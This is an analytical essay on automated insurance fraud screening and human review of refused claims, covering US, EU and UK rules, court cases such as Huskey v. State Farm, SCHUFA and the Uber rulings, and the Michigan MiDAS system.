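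The California Department of Insurance's *SIU Training Compliance* gives the example of a driver who reports a single-vehicle accident on 1 January 2023, five days after taking out the policy. The department treats the new policy, a neighbour's statement and database records of an earlier accident only as red flags. Doorbell camera footage, a towing bill dated before the policy began, or photographs from the previous insurer showing the same damage would support a reasonable belief. A database match is therefore a reason to get the old photographs, which would justify a report if they showed the same damage.

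Even a reasonable belief falls well short of proof, because it requires only that fraud "may have" occurred. A California insurer might have to report a customer to the state even when it lacks the evidence to refuse her claim. This low threshold is one reason not to let software make the reports, since many honest people would meet it.

### When referral is itself the harm

A customer whose claim goes to the SIU could object that the software has already decided something about her. She has to wait, find documents and answer questions from someone who suspects her of a crime, while a neighbour with a similar loss gets paid. EU judges have similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

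The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5973417*, another complaint about Lemonade, shows the burden. Mr S claimed £7,900 on 11 June 2025 for electronics, cash, car keys and designer clothes, which he said burglars had taken while he slept. After concerns arose about the value of the claim and his claims history, the SIU asked him on 5 August for a recorded telephone interview. He complained the same day that Lemonade was passing him from party to party and that the interview was adding to his stress.

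The ombudsman found the enquiries during those eight weeks reasonable, with no significant avoidable delay. She did not have to decide whether Mr S was honest. An insurer can therefore put an honest customer through a long and unpleasant investigation without doing anything wrong, and the customer may get no compensation beyond the payment owed from the start. The decision does not mention whether software prompted the referral.

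The threshold determines how many honest people are investigated. The invented model in the earlier example, with a base rate of 1%, flags 1,980 honest customers and 800 fraudsters, or about two and a half honest people for each fraudster. Suppose a lower threshold raises its detection rate from 80% to 90% and its false positive rate from 2% to 6%. It then catches another 100 fraudsters and flags another 3,960 honest customers, or about 40 more honest people investigated for each extra fraudster caught. The average across all flags would still be under seven to one, which would obscure the much worse ratio among the added flags.

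An honest customer who withdraws her claim because she can't face the process may look more suspicious as a result. In the California training example, withdrawing a claim after it reaches the SIU is another red flag.

### Who gets investigated

A threshold may also burden some groups more than others. Two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, make this argument in a proposed class action against State Farm in Illinois. Their complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, alleges that Black customers have to supply more documents, interact with State Farm employees more often and wait longer for their money than white customers do. The plaintiffs attribute this to automated fraud screening, but only "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it.

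State Farm denies the allegations. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* describes the main published evidence of a disparity, a 2021 YouGov survey of roughly 800 Black and white State Farm homeowners. The survey found significant differences in payment times, paperwork and contacts with the insurer. A customer survey can show such a disparity, but not whether software, staff or differences between the claims caused it.

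According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the plaintiffs sued in December 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed part of the case but let them pursue the theory that the screening has a discriminatory effect. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that they had plausibly alleged a link between State Farm's policy and the disparities. She ruled only on whether the allegations could support a claim.

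The parties then argued about which tools State Farm should have to disclose. In February 2024, the judge supervising discovery noted that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before collecting documents about them. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure. Discovery was still going on in February 2026. Bailey, writing later that year, also says the case is in discovery. Bailey adds that the court refused to dismiss the case in March, which may be a mistaken reference to the 2023 ruling.

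If the plaintiffs are right, a fair final decision on each claim would not have solved the problem, because State Farm could have paid every valid claim in full and still made Black customers wait longer for the money. A reviewer looking at one file couldn't see this pattern, which appears only when someone compares many files.

People can also choose unfairly whom to suspect. The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees 'a Lot of Fraud,' Black Customers See Discrimination* (2022) reports on a former employee, Ms Campbell-Jackson, who says State Farm tried to discredit her after she warned that it was using fraud as a pretext to refuse Black customers' claims. State Farm dismissed her in 2016 for sharing confidential information, which she denies. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission agreed in 2021 that the company had discriminated against her. That finding concerned her treatment,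 so it doesn't establish what happened to the customers.

An older dispute concerned referrals triggered by illness. Waas reported in *WellPoint routinely targets breast cancer patients* (Reuters, April 2010) that software at the American health insurer WellPoint opened a fraud investigation into every policyholder recently diagnosed with breast cancer. Regulators and investigators told Reuters that the company was looking for pretexts to cancel these patients' policies.

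WellPoint called the Reuters story inaccurate and grossly misleading. It said its software looked for a series of diagnostic codes meant to capture illnesses that applicants had probably known about when they applied, and did not single out breast cancer or pregnancy. It added that a committee that included a physician decided whether to rescind, that customers could appeal to a different committee, and that it had rescinded fewer than one in a thousand individual policies in the previous year. Reuters later corrected its story because one of the three patients in it had never been a WellPoint customer (Bakhtiari, 2010, *WellPoint, Sebelius Spar Over Breast Cancer Rescissions*).

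The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. According to Waas, WellPoint had told a congressional committee that it reviewed a customer's claims whenever she was treated for certain conditions, and one code on its list was for breast tumours. Software that covers many illnesses can still send every breast cancer patient for review. The accounts disagree about why WellPoint chose those codes and what it did with the results. The one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't settle this, because it covers all individual policyholders, not just those the software flagged.

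By WellPoint's own account, this was a referral-only design, in which software started the investigation and a committee decided. The choice of trigger still mattered. Suppose 5% of applicants leave something out of their medical history, and an insurer checks 1,000 people with cancer and nobody who is healthy. It will find about 50 omissions. Even if the committee applied the law correctly to each one, people with cancer would lose their cover for omissions that the insurer never looked for in healthy customers.

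WellPoint and California's managed care regulator also disagreed about whether the people at WellPoint had asked the right question. The regulator examined 90 randomly chosen cases in which WellPoint's subsidiary Blue Cross had dropped customers after a costly or life-threatening diagnosis. In 2007 it reported finding no evidence in any of them that the company had first established that the customer's omission was wilful. WellPoint replied that the regulator had applied the wrong legal standard, and that more than 90% of Blue Cross's rescissions had met even that standard. The two figures may describe different sets of cases. But if the regulator was right, human decisions gave those 90 customers little protection, because nobody had looked into their intent.

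### Letting software refuse the clear cases

Supporters of automatic refusals can argue that some cases are so clear that no careful person would decide them differently. For example, a policy that ended in March doesn't cover a pipe that burst in May. A referral-only rule is therefore probably stricter than necessary for refusals that depend only on dates and amounts, as long as the customer can easily get a person to check the dates.

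It works much less well for fraud. Mrs A's pendant receipt clearly matched the earlier claim, but her intent was unclear. Even where the law doesn't require intent, the record or the wording of the question may be wrong.

Another premise is that software treats like cases alike. Courthouse News, reporting on the State Farm lawsuit, notes that automated systems stop any one employee's biases from affecting how the company treats a customer. It also reports the plaintiffs' reply that seemingly neutral economic factors can still carry racial disparities. A biased model can harm all of an insurer's customers, not just those in one handler's caseload. But a model is easier to test than a handler, because the insurer can submit the same claim twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores. Consistency is therefore a better argument for using regularly tested software to flag claims than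 for letting it refuse them.

In March 2026, a Florida bill, HB 527, passed the House and went to a Senate committee. It would stop insurers from refusing or reducing a claim based solely on AI, and would require a qualified person to review each such claim independently. The *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) from AIF, a Florida business lobby, opposes the bill because it adds documentation, disclosure and manual review to existing rules, which could slow claims and raise costs.

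The strongest argument against mandatory review concerns more than cost. Staff would have to review every refusal, and would spend much of their day confirming simple ones, such as those for expired policies. They might get used to approving refusals and then approve a bad fraud refusal too. Honest customers would pay for the reviews through their premiums, and some would wait longer for help because staff were busy with paperwork.

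The lobby's objection is stronger against a rule covering every refusal than against one limited to findings about the customer's conduct. If a reviewer spends an hour on each of the 2,780 claims that the invented model flags, at £60 an hour, the total is about £167,000, or £1.67 for each of the 100,000 claims. At ten hours per flagged claim, it would be nearly £17. That seems a reasonable price for not wrongly refusing up to 1,980 honest customers. The broader rule could cost far more and would prevent fewer serious mistakes per hour of review. Under either rule, insurers could still pay clean claims automatically, which is where most customers would notice the speed.

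The remaining premise, that anyone wrongly refused can appeal, may not hold for everyone. Some people will appeal, but a person with a flooded kitchen may lack the time, money or confidence, and she may not know what the insurer holds against her. If she gives up, the insurer may take her silence as a sign that the refusal was right. It could even add her claim to the fraud cases used to train the next model.

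### Sending every adverse case to a person

A finding of fraud depends on what the customer knew, and the file often doesn't show this, so someone has to ask her. The argument for human decisions usually begins with this question of intent, but the need to ask doesn't show that a human has to do it. A language-model agent could phone Mrs A, ask who had used the receipt before, and check the name against the old claim.

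The argument also needs the premise that somebody must answer for the finding. An investigator who has considered the case can explain her reasons to an ombudsman, face questions about them in court, and change her mind when the customer produces a second pendant. Without her, the insurer may still answer for the finding as a company, and a manager can answer for the choice of model and threshold. But the manager can only say that the system is wrong about, say, one customer in fifty. He can't say why he believes that this customer lied, because he never considered the question.

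This reason doesn't depend on software being less accurate than people, so it would still hold if models improved, but the downside of requiring a human decision would grow. If investigators' decisions led to three false accusations per thousand honest customers and software's led to only one, requiring a human decision would mean two more. Many people would accept that when the outcome is a fraud marker or a report to the police, but fewer would accept it for a dispute about a £30 cable, which an insurer could settle without calling anyone dishonest.

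### Limiting referral as well

The most demanding position is that the same caution should apply to the referral, so an insurer should have to justify whom it investigates as well as whom it refuses. On this view, an investigation harms even the customers it clears, most flagged customers may be honest, and the insurer bears only part of the harm. Delay may even save the insurer money if honest customers withdraw.

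Insurers can fairly object that less investigation means more fraud, which other customers pay for. In California they also have limited discretion, since one red flag obliges the SIU to look into the claim. The California Code of Regulations' *SIU Staffing* lists the number of claims and the volume of suspected fraud among the factors for judging whether an SIU has enough staff, so an insurer can't deal with too many flags by leaving them unread. Because every extra flag takes up an investigator's time, the insurer has some financial reason not to set the threshold too low.

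The insurer can avoid much of the conflict, without ignoring suspicious claims, by investigating in stages. It can request the former insurer's file before it interviews the homeowner. If the evidence gives no reason to doubt the rest of her claim, it can pay for her carpet while it looks into the watch. It can also set a date by which someone must close the inquiry or explain why it is still open, and refuse to use some triggers, such as an expensive diagnosis, unless it can show that they indicate a false answer better than chance.

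### Choices that affect the reviewer's independence

Seeing the score first may influence how reviewers read the rest of the file. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have formed the same judgment by independent means from people whose judgment depends on how the system represents the case. An insurer can protect a reviewer's independence by hiding the score until she has written down a provisional view. She can then see the score and explain any disagreement with it. Baum and Laux suggest making such disagreements visible to disrupt automation bias. But hiding the score may withhold useful information, and an investigator with a long queue needs some ranking to know where to start. The insurer can use the score to order the queue without showing it on the file.

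Hiding the score achieves little if every file in the queue is there because software flagged it. An insurer can mix in some unflagged claims, so that reviewers can no longer assume something is wrong with a file because it is in the queue. Reviewers should check the unflagged claims on paper, without contacting the customer or delaying payment.

The same sample can help the insurer estimate how much fraud the model misses, but only if it is large. In the invented example, about 0.2% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 500 would contain about one fraudulent claim and a sample of 5,000 about ten. Paper checks would also miss frauds that only an interview or inspection could reveal.

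Specific reasons are more useful to the reviewer. She can't test "Score 74, high risk", but from "The customer answered no to question 7, but CUE lists a water claim at another address" she can see which question to reread and which insurer to call. A long explanation from a language model may be worse than a short list of mismatches, since Sharma's agent produced coherent rationales for its mistakes too. The reviewer should also give reasons, whether or not she clears the customer. California's five questions are a good start, and an insurer could add a sixth about what innocent explanation she considered and how she tested it.

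When the insurer misses a deadline, the default should not penalize the customer for the delay. Sending the overdue case to a supervisor is usually the best choice, because automatic payment would reward fraudsters whenever the queue grew long, and waiting would leave honest customers without money. The supervisor also needs a deadline, so that the claim isn't held up again. If the customer hasn't replied, a person should check that she received and understood the request before anyone closes the claim.

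One reviewer can't do all of this. Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight, in which different people watch individual decisions, patterns across many decisions, and compliance with the rules. This suits fraud screening because the investigator with the homeowner's file can find out whose water claim it was, and someone with a year of referrals can check whether customers from some neighbourhoods wait longer.

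An insurer can also ask outsiders to check its most serious decisions. Waas quotes Victoria Veltri of Connecticut's Office of the Healthcare Advocate, who had seen no Aetna cases in her office since the company adopted third-party review of rescissions. One official's impression is weak evidence, and Aetna may have rescinded fewer policies. That would still be a benefit if it happened because Aetna stopped proposing rescissions it couldn't defend to an outside reviewer.

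## Which rules require a person to decide

Whether an insurer must send refusals to a person, or rescissions to an outside reviewer, depends on where the customer lives and what kind of policy she has. An insurer may also do so voluntarily because it thinks this is fairer. Several American states now forbid health insurers to refuse coverage for treatment on the basis of software alone, but as of December 2026 no state appears to have enacted a similar law for home, motor or life claims. The EU limits automated decisions that have serious effects on people, whatever the industry. The UK inherited that rule and has since relaxed it.

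Some of the texts on whether a person must decide are not law. The main American text is guidance from supervisors. Florida's bill on human review failed in March 2026. Suppliers of AI models also set their own conditions in their contracts.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

The NAIC (2023) adopted its model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, on 4 December 2023. It is a template that each state's insurance department can issue under its own name. A department that issues it creates no new law. It reminds insurers that existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling apply however an insurer reaches a decision, and describes the controls it expects to find.

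Under those laws, an insurer's decisions must at least not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, but a person doesn't have to make them. Insurers should have a written programme for any AI that makes or supports decisions, with controls that match the risk to consumers. To judge that risk, an insurer considers the kind of decision, the harm it could do, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on other companies' data and models.

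Human involvement is therefore one of five considerations. An insurer would not breach the bulletin merely by letting its software refuse burst-pipe claims on its own, though it should have stronger controls than an insurer whose software only refers them. The insurer largely decides how much stronger, because the controls depend on its own assessment of the risk.

The bulletin lists fraud detection among the uses that the programme should cover. Software that only refers cases is also within the bulletin's scope, because it supports a decision. But the harm the bulletin addresses is limited to an "adverse consumer outcome", which it defines as a decision that both hurts the customer and violates insurance standards. A slow but lawful investigation of an honest homeowner would therefore not count.

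By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to an NAIC list (2026). The latest was Hawaii, in December 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own regulation or guidance, and Florida appeared in neither group. The NAIC cautions that the list doesn't show whether each state adopted every element of the model bulletin.

### Software that influences a decision without making it

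An insurer with a referral-only design could argue that supervisors have no reason to examine its software because the software makes no decisions. The American Council of Life Insurers made a similar argument on 7 December 2025, when an NAIC working group was editing a questionnaire for examiners who look into insurers' AI. According to the draft minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Karin Gyger of the council suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions.

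Amanda Theisen of Iowa's insurance department replied that such systems still influence decisions and should stay in the questionnaire. Mary Block of Vermont agreed. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the model bulletin defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, so a narrower questionnaire would not have matched the bulletin. The working group did not make the change.

Gyger also wanted the questionnaire to cover only direct effects on consumers, because indirect ones are hard to define. Jamie Walker of Texas answered that indirect risks can become material when combined, though she accepted that a pilot should concentrate on direct ones. David Snyder, who represented property and casualty insurers, asked for a focus on systems that could affect consumers or a company's finances, or that act without human involvement.

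If Gyger's exclusion had applied to home insurance, it would have hidden most of the fraud models there from supervisors, because those models leave the decision to a person. It would also have hidden the kind of screening at issue in the State Farm and WellPoint disputes. The industry had a reasonable point about cost, since a supervisor with few staff may learn more from one model that refuses claims without a person than from twenty that sort claims for staff to review. But supervisors can ask about every model and still spend most of their time on the riskiest.

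The argument was about the questionnaire, so its outcome gave insurers no new duty to have a person decide anything.

### Florida's attempt

Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025) would have required a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim. It did not become law, and a 2026 bill again proposed such a requirement, in the same new section of the insurance code.

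That second bill was HB 527. Its sponsor, Hillary Cassel, is a lawyer who represents policyholders, according to the Insurance Journal (2025). The House passed it by 108 votes to none on 5 March 2026. The Senate sent it to its Rules Committee the same day, and it died there on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's official history (2026). A companion bill, SB 202, died in another Senate committee that day.

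The text that the House approved, Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), expressly allowed software to recommend a refusal. But only a person with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim could refuse it or reduce the payment. If AI had assisted, she first had to do three things:

- analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI
- review the accuracy of the AI's output
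- determine that the claim was not payable, or that the payment should be lower

The insurer had to record who decided, when and on what basis, including any information from the AI. Its letter to the customer had to give contact details and an identifying number for the reviewer, and state that AI was not the sole basis for the refusal.

"Independently" could mean that the reviewer forms her view before she sees the output, or only that she does her own analysis after seeing it. She must see the output at some point because she has a duty to check it. Writing down a provisional view before seeing it would have satisfied either reading.

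*Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), a December staff analysis from the Florida House of Representatives, describes an earlier version of the bill that also covered "algorithms", meaning clearly specified mathematical processes. The version the House passed mentions only AI and machine learning. A fixed rule that flags claims made within thirty days of a policy's start might therefore not have triggered the duty of independent analysis, depending on how broadly a court read "artificial intelligence system". The rule still could not have refused the claim, because the bill required a person to make every decision to refuse a claim.

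The Florida bill would have given the burst-pipe homeowner less protection than its title, "Mandatory human reviews", suggests. It would have required the reviewer to have legal authority, but not training in fraud or enough time for each file. The reviewer would not have had to speak to the homeowner or consider an innocent explanation. The bill covered only refused and reduced claims, so it would not have stopped software from referring the homeowner to the SIU, reporting her to the state or entering a fraud marker without anyone's approval.

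### Where American law does require a person

Legislatures have gone further in health insurance. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) lists seven state laws enacted this year on AI in coverage or reimbursement decisions. Since 1 October, for example, Alabama's SB 63 has barred insurers from letting AI alone make coverage decisions.

State laws word the requirement differently. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Utah's SB 319, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires health professionals to base refusals on their own medical judgment, separate from the AI's recommendation. Washington's SB 5395 prohibits health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care. Colorado General Assembly's *HB26 1139* (2026) summarises a law signed on 3 June that requires a clinician or another competent regulated professional to review a refusal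 on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer can issue it.

Georgia's SB 444 is stricter about who reviews refusals. According to an article on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' commentary, AI may not issue a refusal to a patient until a qualified person has conducted a review that includes a clinical peer, and software may never override that peer's judgment.

These laws are a limited model for fraud rules because they mostly concern whether a patient needs a treatment, which a doctor is better qualified to judge than a claims clerk. No profession is similarly qualified to judge whether a homeowner forgot an old claim or hid it. The word "delay" in the Washington law is still worth borrowing for a fraud rule, because it could cover an investigation that holds up a payment for months without anyone refusing it.

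For home, motor and life claims, insurers must follow the general duties in state claims laws and, in about half the states, the model bulletin. In autumn 2026 another Mondaq article called Colorado the only state imposing new requirements through legislation, evidently not counting the health laws.

### Colorado's right to human review, and who has it

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

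The text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", which can include a decision on an insurance claim. Someone who receives an adverse outcome may ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
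- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

For the homeowner, primary evidence would include the old insurer's file as well as the database entry. This describes a useful review better than Florida's does, because it covers evidence, training and deference to the machine. But it applies only after the decision and only if the customer asks.

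Many insurance customers won't have this right, because the act treats an insurer as compliant in its insurance business if it is subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's insurance law. That section comes from an earlier law, SB 21-169, which forbids insurers from using external consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The earlier law covers algorithms that inform human decisions as well as those that replace them, but it doesn't require a person to decide.

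The position of home insurers is less clear. SB 21-169 covers any insurance practice, but it applies through rules that the insurance commissioner adopts. The main governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, originally covered life insurance. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended it to private motor and health cover on 15 October 2025, so it still doesn't cover home insurance. If a home insurer is not subject to the older law, the act requires it to give the customer notice and an explanation after an adverse outcome. The explanation must describe the right to human review, but the act doesn't clearly state whether the insurer must also provide that review.

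Another provision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". This could exclude every fraud score from the act, or the last phrase could limit the whole list to controls that some law requires. An insurer could also argue that the exclusion covers the score, while a customer could reply that refusing her claim is an ordinary claims decision that the score influenced. The act seems unlikely to cover a bare referral on any of these readings, since it also excludes administrative routing that does not materially influence the outcome.

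Having a person in the process doesn't automatically exempt a company that the act covers. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with California's privacy regulations, which exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. In Colorado, a company would have to argue that its reviewer used so much independent judgment that the software didn't materially influence the result. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explains that, under the rules Colorado proposed in August, the state would presume such influence if the decision-maker had seen a person's score and the outcome agreed with it, though the company could rebut the presumption with evidence.

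The state revised its proposal in October and adopted final rules in November. Enforcement may start later than 1 January because xAI, which makes the Grok models, has challenged the act in court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to request an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

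### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to insurers since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a claim or voiding a policy would normally meet that test, because it determines what the insurer owes them.

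The article allows automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

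An insurer can rely on the contract exception only if automatic refusals are "necessary" to perform its contracts. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities read that word narrowly, so the exception fails if a less intrusive method would work. Speed may justify paying thousands of small claims automatically after a storm, but it is a weak reason for refusing a suspected fraudster without human review, since most insurers already employ investigators to review such cases. According to a recital to the GDPR, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring, but the insurer would need to point to such a law.

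Under the same guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. A company would struggle to show that the reviewer with 36 seconds for each refusal met that standard.

### A score that someone else relies on

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores in its judgment of 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

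The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before it, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's step counted, there would be a gap in the customer's protection, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it to her under the rules on automated decisions. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a customer doesn't have to invoke it first.

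A fraud score resembles a credit score in some ways, but the comparison depends on how often a flag leads to refusal. In the invented example with a base rate of 1%, 29 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent. If investigators clear the other 71, at most 29 are refused. If they refuse 95, a high score nearly always leads to refusal, and the insurer is in much the same position as SCHUFA's lenders, even though a person signs every letter.

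The gap that worried the court could arise when a vendor scores claims for several insurers. It is less of a problem when an insurer builds its own model, because the insurer knows how the score works and is also responsible for the refusal.

The referral itself is the difficult case. The software may determine it completely, so whether Article 22 applies depends on whether being investigated affects the customer as significantly as a legal decision would. A request for one more receipt probably does not, but waiting eight weeks for the money to replace a kitchen and being interviewed under suspicion might. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this, so an insurer that relies on referral-only screening should not assume that Article 22 never applies to the referral.

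### Uber's token reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human review of fraud flags on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that people on its risk team had investigated before it acted, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the deactivations, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind those decisions.

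The facts of this ruling are closer to insurance fraud flagging than those of SCHUFA, because software raised a suspicion of dishonesty and the company said a person had confirmed it. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere or directly bind insurers, and losing access to work is usually worse than losing a claim for a watch. But an insurer that accuses a customer of fraud would have trouble explaining why its reviewers should meet a lower standard than Uber's.

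### Fraud detection in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a separate law that lists high-risk uses in Annex III. A company that uses a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet.

Commentators disagree about whether insurance fraud detection is exempt, largely because they read two neighbouring entries together. The first covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The second covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance and has no such exception.

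Recital 58 states that systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. That phrase doesn't obviously cover a tool that an insurer buys to reduce its losses. A recital also can't create an exemption that the law itself lacks, although it helps courts interpret the law.

The disagreement matters little for home and motor claims, because Annex III doesn't list them. A tool that only screens life or health claims for fraud is also hard to describe as risk assessment or pricing. The doubtful case is a tool that checks what applicants for life or health cover say and uses the result in setting the premium. An insurer couldn't safely rely on the label "fraud detection" to keep that tool out of the high-risk class.

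Annex III also lists emotion recognition, which the act defines to include inferring people's intentions from biometric data. Voice analysis software like Clearspeed's might fall into that category if an insurer used it in the EU, even for a property claim such as a burst pipe.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of August 2025 covers systems outside the high-risk class. It is guidance for national supervisors that interprets existing insurance law without adding duties. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk and to provide human oversight throughout a system's life, with clear responsibilities up to the board and training for the staff involved. The opinion covers a home insurer's fraud model, even one that only refers claims for review. But it doesn't require a person to make each decision, so in the EU that requirement still comes mainly from Article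 22.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, reverse the default for most data, so a company may now take significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. It must tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions based on health or other sensitive data remain much more restricted.

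A UK home insurer could therefore let software refuse the burst-pipe claim, as long as the homeowner could then get a person to review it. This is a real change for her, because the previous rule in principle required a person to be involved before the claim was refused.

The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In practice, meaningful involvement means review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. The extent of profiling is also relevant to this test, and a fraud score is a form of profiling. In its 2023 guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation actively, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to overrule it. The ICO has been revising its guidance for the new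 act, so an insurer should check for a later version. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, has no rule that a person must decide a claim. Its claims rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. Unreasonable rejection includes avoiding a policy without good reason. The rules apply equally whether the mishandling comes from an investigator or a model. They also cover claims referred for investigation, so a needlessly long investigation breaches the requirement to be prompt.

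### Conditions from AI suppliers

An insurer that builds an agent on someone else's model also accepts the supplier's terms. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classes insurance underwriting, claims processing and coverage decisions as high-risk uses. A qualified professional must review the output before the business finalises the decision, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. These conditions apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. An agent that drafts notes for a claims handler might not count as consumer-facing, even though its notes could lead the handler to reject a consumer's claim.

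OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. They don't specify how thorough the review must be.

These terms can be stricter than the law. Even if no statute stops an American home insurer from automating refusals, using one of these models to do so could breach its contract with the supplier. But the supplier would have to discover the breach and act on it, and the homeowner is not a party to the contract. The supplier can also change the terms without asking anyone, so an insurer can't treat them as a lasting substitute for its own rule.

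### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | What a person must do | Does it cover a bare referral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance, December 2023; 24 states and D.C. by May 2026 | AI that makes or supports insurance decisions | Nothing specific; human involvement affects the controls needed | Yes |
| Florida HB 527 | Failed bill; died 13 March 2026 | Refusing a claim or reducing payment | Decide; if AI assisted, also analyse the claim independently and check the output | No |
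| State health laws | Binding; several enacted in 2026 | Mostly refusal of treatment or cover | Review or decide, often as a clinician | Usually not; Washington's also limits delay |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Binding from 1 January 2027; enforcement may be delayed | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Review on request, but many insurers count as already compliant | Probably not |
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding since May 2018 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a real part in the decision, or intervene on request where an exception applies | Only if the referral itself has such effects; unsettled |
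| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024; high-risk duties not yet in effect | A use listed in Annex III | Oversee the system with competence, training and authority | Not for ordinary home or motor screening; possibly for voice analysis |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance, August 2025 | Insurance AI outside the prohibited and high-risk classes | Oversee the system in proportion to the risk | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Binding since February 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the customer asks; stricter limits for sensitive data | Only if the referral itself has a significant effect |
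| FCA claims rules | Binding | Handling a claim | Nothing specific; the insurer must be prompt and fair | Yes, as part of handling the claim |
| Anthropic's terms | Contract, September 2025 version | Consumer-facing insurance uses | Review the output before the decision is final, as a qualified professional | Probably not |
| OpenAI's terms | Contract, October 2025 version | Automating a high-stakes insurance decision | Review it | Probably not |

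## Whether human reviewers correct wrong flags

Rules that require human review depend on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. Some evidence on whether they do comes from Michigan, where the Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect unemployment benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The software made many fraud findings alone, and staff took part in others. When the agency later reviewed these findings, it reversed most of the automatic ones and nearly half of those that had involved staff.

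### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Judge David Lawson described the system in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). He called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, and the agency had written them. A case could go through all these steps without anyone looking at it:

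1. The software found a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent her a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.
3. If she missed the deadline, it recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If she replied, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she had also indicated that she did not mean to give false information.
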